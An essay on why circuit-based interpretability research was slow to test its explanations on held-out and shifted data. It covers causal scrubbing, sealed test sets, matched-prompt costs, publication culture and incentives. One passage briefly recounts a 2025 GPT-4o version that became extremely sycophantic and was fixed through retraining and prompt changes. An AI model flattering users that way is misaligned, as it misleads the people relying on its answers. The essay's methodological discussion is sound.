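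Validation was less established for SAE features. For years researchers compared SAEs mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which doesn't guarantee that another SAE would learn the same features. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Testing a feature only on new text won't reveal whether it depends on the SAE's size.

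Circuit researchers did not inherit a practice of validating on new data. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) evaluates circuits by faithfulness, minimality and completeness. None of these criteria, which Sharkey and colleagues also describe, requires new prompts.

Choosing which connections to keep in a circuit is a form of fitting, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Under one way of dividing the networks into components, GPT-2 small has 2,041 connections and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B has 43,993. A search uses the discovery prompts to decide whether to keep each one, so it has many opportunities to keep connections that mattered on those prompts only by chance.

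### A sealed test for circuits

By 2026, at least some circuit researchers, including Yao and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues, were splitting their data into training and held-out sets, as probe researchers do.

The fullest validation on new data is in Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* (2026), where it was particularly needed. The method changes the model so that a behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. In each round, a program ranks the remaining connections by importance and cuts the least important 30 per cent. It then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, until what is left reproduces the original model's outputs. If task accuracy falls more than five percentage points below the full network's, or the model gets more than 5 per cent worse at predicting ordinary text, the program undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

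A method like this could easily produce a circuit that works only on the prompts used to build it. Senthil Kumar therefore used three separate sets of examples for each task and model:

- 2,000 training examples, for ranking connections and training the adapter.
- 2,000 validation examples, for deciding whether to accept each cut.
- 1,000 sealed test examples, which the program read once, after it had chosen the final circuit.

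The validation set isn't enough, because the program checks it after every cut. Over many rounds, the program can accept a circuit that happened to do well on those 2,000 examples, just as the highest-scoring of 144 useless heads can look important by chance. The sealed examples avoid this problem because they can't influence any decision.

Senthil Kumar ran the method on four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, repeating a sequence and completing the documentation of a Python function. Each task was run with eight models and three random seeds, for a total of 96 runs. All 96 circuits met the accuracy limit on the validation examples, as the procedure guarantees, and 91 also met it on the sealed examples. The other five missed it by a median of 0.9 percentage points.

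This is a small loss, and chance could explain much of it. The method looks for the smallest circuit that stays within the limit, so many of the final circuits should be close to that limit. With 1,000 test examples, a circuit with a true accuracy of 75 per cent will often score a point or so higher or lower. Results on the sealed test mostly matched those on the validation examples, as usually happens when new data comes from the same source.

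The circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the strongest existing method, and smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model. On the sealed examples, the typical circuit chose the same answer as the original model 96.5 per cent of the time. Senthil Kumar could check this directly because the original model was still available. Without this check, a circuit in a retrained model might explain only the retrained model.

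One part of the study tested the modified model, but not the circuit, on new data. The program had kept the model's performance on ordinary text within 5 per cent of the original, but only on the text it used for that check. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles the program never used, the typical model was 9 per cent worse by the same measure.

Senthil Kumar did not run a comparable test on the circuits themselves, and cautions that the results may not transfer to other distributions. Scripts generated the examples, so the sealed set contains new sentences of a familiar kind. Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits changed considerably with the template, so an agreement circuit could pass Senthil Kumar's sealed test and still fail on a sentence built another way.

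## Why did adoption lag?

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to use several datasets, yet five years later many circuit researchers still tested only on the kind of prompt they had started with. There are at least five plausible reasons for the delay, and the conditions behind them are mostly well documented. It is harder to show that these conditions caused the delay, because the only direct evidence is a few people's accounts of their own work.

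### Explanations came attached to a dataset

In practice, circuit researchers define a task by the prompts they collect to represent it. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers usually keep just enough connections to reproduce most of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80 per cent, on held-out prompts from the same dataset, so a circuit can pass this check and still fail when the wording changes.

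The most explicit version of this idea is causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2022. It works like this:

1. Choose a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for each input. The behaviour to explain is the expected value of f over D, which is its average over inputs drawn from D. Usually f is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, so the behaviour is that the model predicts well on D.
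2. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the network. Parts without a match are, according to the hypothesis, unimportant.
3. Work out which activations the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. To borrow an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), if a part detects whether the input is even, its activation on one even input should do just as well for another. An unimportant part can take its activation from any input in D.
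4. Work back from the output and make all the permitted swaps at once, choosing each replacement at random from the inputs in D that qualify.
5. Average f over many such runs and compare the result with the original average.

In Redwood's example, each input is a row of numbers. One part of the network supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, and another does the same for the second number. The first part's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4) because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but the second part's activation can't, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

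The score is 100 per cent if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0 if they raise it to what it would be with randomly shuffled labels. For example, if the loss were 0 for the original model, 4 with shuffled labels and 1 after the swaps, the score would be 75 per cent. Redwood's full explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance scored 72 per cent. Redwood's first explanation of how a two-layer model copies from earlier text scored 35 per cent, and an edited version scored 86 per cent.

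The procedure averages the behaviour over D, draws the replacements from D, and scores an explanation by how much of that average remains after the swaps. An explanation could therefore fail on every input outside D without any change in its score. For the copying model, D was a selection of web text in which copying was likely to help, so the 86 per cent doesn't measure how well the explanation works on the rest of the web text, let alone on inputs less similar to D.

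Redwood acknowledged part of this. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in D. In the earlier invented example, a wrong hypothesis about the head that copies the first name would score as well as the right one until the researcher added prompts to D with the names reversed. The method allows researchers to add such prompts but doesn't require it.

Rai and colleagues measured how well circuits found on narrow datasets work on other versions of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four familiar tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then ran the circuits on each other's held-out prompts. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. In one task, the model had to recall which object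 is in which box. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A broader discovery dataset doesn't necessarily solve this. Rai and colleagues also found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of box questions and addition problems. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as each single-task circuit did on its own task. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might have concluded that one mechanism handled both tasks.

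Researchers' practice of defining explanations relative to a dataset is well documented. This may have slowed the move to testing on shifted data, though that is conjecture. The conjecture is reasonable because a researcher who had explained the behaviour on the dataset had finished the job as the method defined it. The risk that an explanation holds only on its dataset may also have grown as the tools improved. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility that a variable researchers locate inside a network exists only on the narrow set of inputs they used to locate it. It argues that this question matters more as methods that learn where to look become more powerful and so better at overfitting.

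### No answer key

Explanations of large networks can't be checked against known correct answers, so a wrong one can go unnoticed for years. An overfit classifier, by contrast, can usually be detected from its score on a public test set.

Many researchers have noted that interpretability lacks accepted standards for evaluation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, reports that most studies use ad hoc evaluations without a shared theory, which makes progress difficult to measure. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave a similar reason for inventing causal scrubbing, writing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that there had been little work on how well interpretations explain anything. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the lack of accepted standards as a problem and left open whether explanations have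 an objective ground truth.

Existing scores can mislead. *CircuitKIT* cites evidence that changing how the rest of the network is switched off can reverse the ranking of methods. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the usual faithfulness score can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. They compared edited versions of previously identified circuits, including the IOI circuit. They suggest that replacing the signals from outside a circuit changes the conditions in which its components work, so a circuit may score well because it suits those altered conditions, even though it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

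Scores can be hard to interpret, even for the people who invent them. Some months after causal scrubbing was published, a member of the team wrote in the comments that their biggest regret was thinking they knew what the numbers meant. They could not tell whether a score of 50 per cent meant an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing some minor factors.

Researchers can test a circuit on new prompts without knowing the correct circuit, because they only need to check whether it reproduces the model's output. The lack of ground truth therefore explains why mistakes went uncaught better than it explains why researchers didn't run the test. Unreliable scores may have made the test less attractive, because a bad result could come from a flaw in either the circuit or the score, but there is no direct evidence that this deterred anyone.

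### Matched prompts are expensive

Activation patching needs a second input to take values from, so most methods use paired prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs from it only in the detail under study. Wu and colleagues paired sentences that begin "The [singular noun] that [singular verb] the [noun]" with the same sentences in the plural. They used templates to control the difference between the two prompts in each pair.

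The two prompts in a pair normally need the same number of tokens too, because methods usually copy a value to the same position in the other prompt. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how the language model Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, calls this an important constraint. Each input and output in its corrupted prompts had to be as long as the original. Wang and colleagues had avoided the problem by using only one-token names, places and objects, but swapping one name for another in ordinary prose may add a token and move everything after it.

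*CircuitKIT* describes building such pairs from ordinary data as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit research largely confined to a few standard tasks. The paper emphasizes the problem a little too much, since its software is meant to solve it, but 11 of the 13 methods in the toolkit do need pairs. Of the other two, one learns which components it can switch off while the model still does the task, and the other splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the network.

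*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the length requirement by labeling the stretches of text that play the same role in different examples. In an IOI sentence, these might be the first name, the second name and the place. The method can then compare roles instead of token positions, so the examples can vary in length.

The effort of making validation data is documented, but it explains only part of the delay. Held-out prompts of the same kind take almost no effort, because a template generator can produce thousands more. Shifted data takes more work, but not a prohibitive amount. Yao and colleagues wrote the missing half of 80 pairs by hand to test their agreement circuit on Wikipedia sentences. Rai and colleagues' variants were mostly new templates, which take some thought but little money. The effort probably discouraged researchers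 from testing circuits on ordinary prose, but it is a weaker explanation for why they didn't try additional templates.

### Forums, company sites and peer review

Adoption may also have lagged because much of the field grew up outside academic publishing. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly shared their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Anthropic published its circuits research on its own site. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

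Meanwhile, language-technology researchers had been studying the insides of networks since about 2016, with their own workshop from 2018 and a track at the main ACL conference from 2020. They had already argued about controls, and critics had demanded proper baselines after some early probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Many of the newcomers didn't know this literature. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their language-model readings with work from 2021 or 2022, after the main arguments about probes. Researchers in the older community complained publicly that the newer one kept reinventing their methods.

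The separation is documented, and it could have slowed the spread of a norm because people often learn what counts as a sufficient test from reviewers and from the papers they have to cite. But peer reviewers did not reliably demand tests on new data either. The IOI study appeared at an academic conference in 2023 without a formal held-out split, and Lan and colleagues describe two contradictory accounts of one mechanism that had both passed review. The forums also hosted critical work, including causal scrubbing and Casper's critique.

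Reviewers' lack of time to run code is a weaker explanation, because they can tell just by reading a paper that it has no test on new prompts. Bai and colleagues mention this lack of time but don't measure it.

### A stricter test makes a worse paper

Räuker and colleagues complained in 2022 that cherry-picking made interpretability methods look better than they were. Researchers have a similar incentive to skip tests on new data. Such a test can lower the score or complicate the paper's conclusions, and the paper may be just as publishable without it.

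The best evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a stricter test that few researchers adopted. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, suggested that it was moderately annoying to implement and that researchers had little incentive to get it working because it made their explanations look bad. He also suggested that the field was not very focused on checking whether its explanations were faithful, or persuaded that a poor score meant something was importantly wrong. A commenter replied that people had used the method with some success on very small models, including to confirm answers to Casper's challenges, but agreed that its consistently poor scores were part of the problem.

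Redwood's results show why a researcher who wanted a high score would do well to claim less. Its explanation of the bracket model made three claims. Testing the first with the second gave a score of 88 per cent, testing the first with the third gave 84, and testing all three gave 72. A hypothesis that specifies more allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, and Shlegeris has since concluded that very faithful explanations are out of reach beyond toy models.

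This testimony concerns a strict test on familiar data. Applying it to shifted data is an inference, though the two tests have the same drawback for an author. There is no comparison of how reviewers treat otherwise similar papers with and without such a test. A good result on shifted data can also help a paper, and many of the probe papers that Stacey and colleagues counted reported one. The incentive to test on shifted data seems to depend on whether a paper offers a tool that has to work elsewhere or an account of something its authors found.

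### The case for waiting

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn, argues that a young field should not hurry to adopt fixed tests. Researchers in established sciences can rely on a few standard measurements because they already know which hypotheses are worth comparing, but interpretability researchers don't. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and testing the listed options, however carefully, would not have found the right answer.

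They also warn that measuring the wrong thing precisely can look like rigour. In their own work on extracting features, summary statistics made one technique look very promising, and they discovered that it had misled them only when they looked at the features themselves. They argue that some patterns are too intricate to be noise. Robert Hooke, for example, would have been right that he saw cells through his microscope even if he had first examined hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them.

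This answers the worry about luck well but the worry about narrow data poorly, because a dataset can produce striking patterns too. The song questions that most activated neuron 221 in BERT had an obvious theme, but it came partly from the website that supplied the questions. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that a pattern counts only if it can't have come from some other source, and they give saliency maps as an example of images whose structure may come mostly from the input. Looking at a second dataset is a simple way to apply this rule. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

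Another defence is that an explanation may be honest and complete even if it covers only one dataset. Explaining how GPT-2 small handles 15 templates can show that such explanations are possible, which was worth knowing in 2022. Joshi and colleagues list findings that did not generalise, including edits to a model that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt. They allow that such limited evidence "might suffice for exploration", but don't think it suffices where safety depends on the result. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests in an experiment, the researcher may say that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that it will work on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards).

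A narrow explanation also did little harm while nobody relied on it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford discusses the version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no circuit played a part. A circuit that nobody used to make the decision could have failed on other prompts without anyone noticing.

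Potts wants interpretability research to stay "creative, chaotic", with firmer theory and more concrete successes. Potts has argued that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than anyone else in AI, and that their field is in no worse shape than the others. When reports suggested that data contamination explained some supposed breakthroughs in post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant), researchers there carried on and made progress without declaring a crisis.

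The comparison is fair about morale but less reassuring about new data, because people who train models usually have a public benchmark, however flawed, that others can rerun, and circuit researchers often have none. The case for exploration also doesn't justify much delay in testing a claim once it has been made. Researchers can explore freely, find something, and then spend an afternoon testing it on a different template. That would have been a lot to ask before anyone had found a circuit in a language model, but it was a much smaller request by 2026, when researchers had been studying the IOI circuit for four years.

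### Did probing get there any sooner?

Probe researchers were slow to test on shifted data, even though they habitually held out data and had most of the advantages that circuit researchers lacked. Probes have labels, so there is an obvious score, and they don't need matched pairs of prompts. Many probe studies also went through peer review in a community that cared about controls.

Probing researchers do not seem to have adopted tests on shifted data quickly. The first probes of language models date from about 2016, and the debates of the next few years were about random baselines, how complicated a probe should be, and whether the model used the information that the probe found. Some researchers did look at shifted data, and Joshi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lovering and others for the finding that probes fail under distribution shift. But the only count of such tests covers papers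 from 2024 onwards, and only probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Mechanistic work on language models began around 2021, and Friedman and colleagues were testing simplified models on shifted data by 2023, so circuit research may not have been any slower than probing relative to its age. This comparison relies on a few dates from a large literature, and a count of early probe papers could change it.

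Probing used train/test splits but didn't clearly meet some other standards of good practice. In a table of common methods, Lee and colleagues rate probing as reproducible but give it only a "maybe" for whether its claims can be proven false and whether it predicts anything new. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards.

Probe researchers seem to have adopted tests on shifted data most readily once they were building detectors for other people. Those users would soon notice if a probe failed on unfamiliar questions, but most circuits have no users who would notice such a failure.
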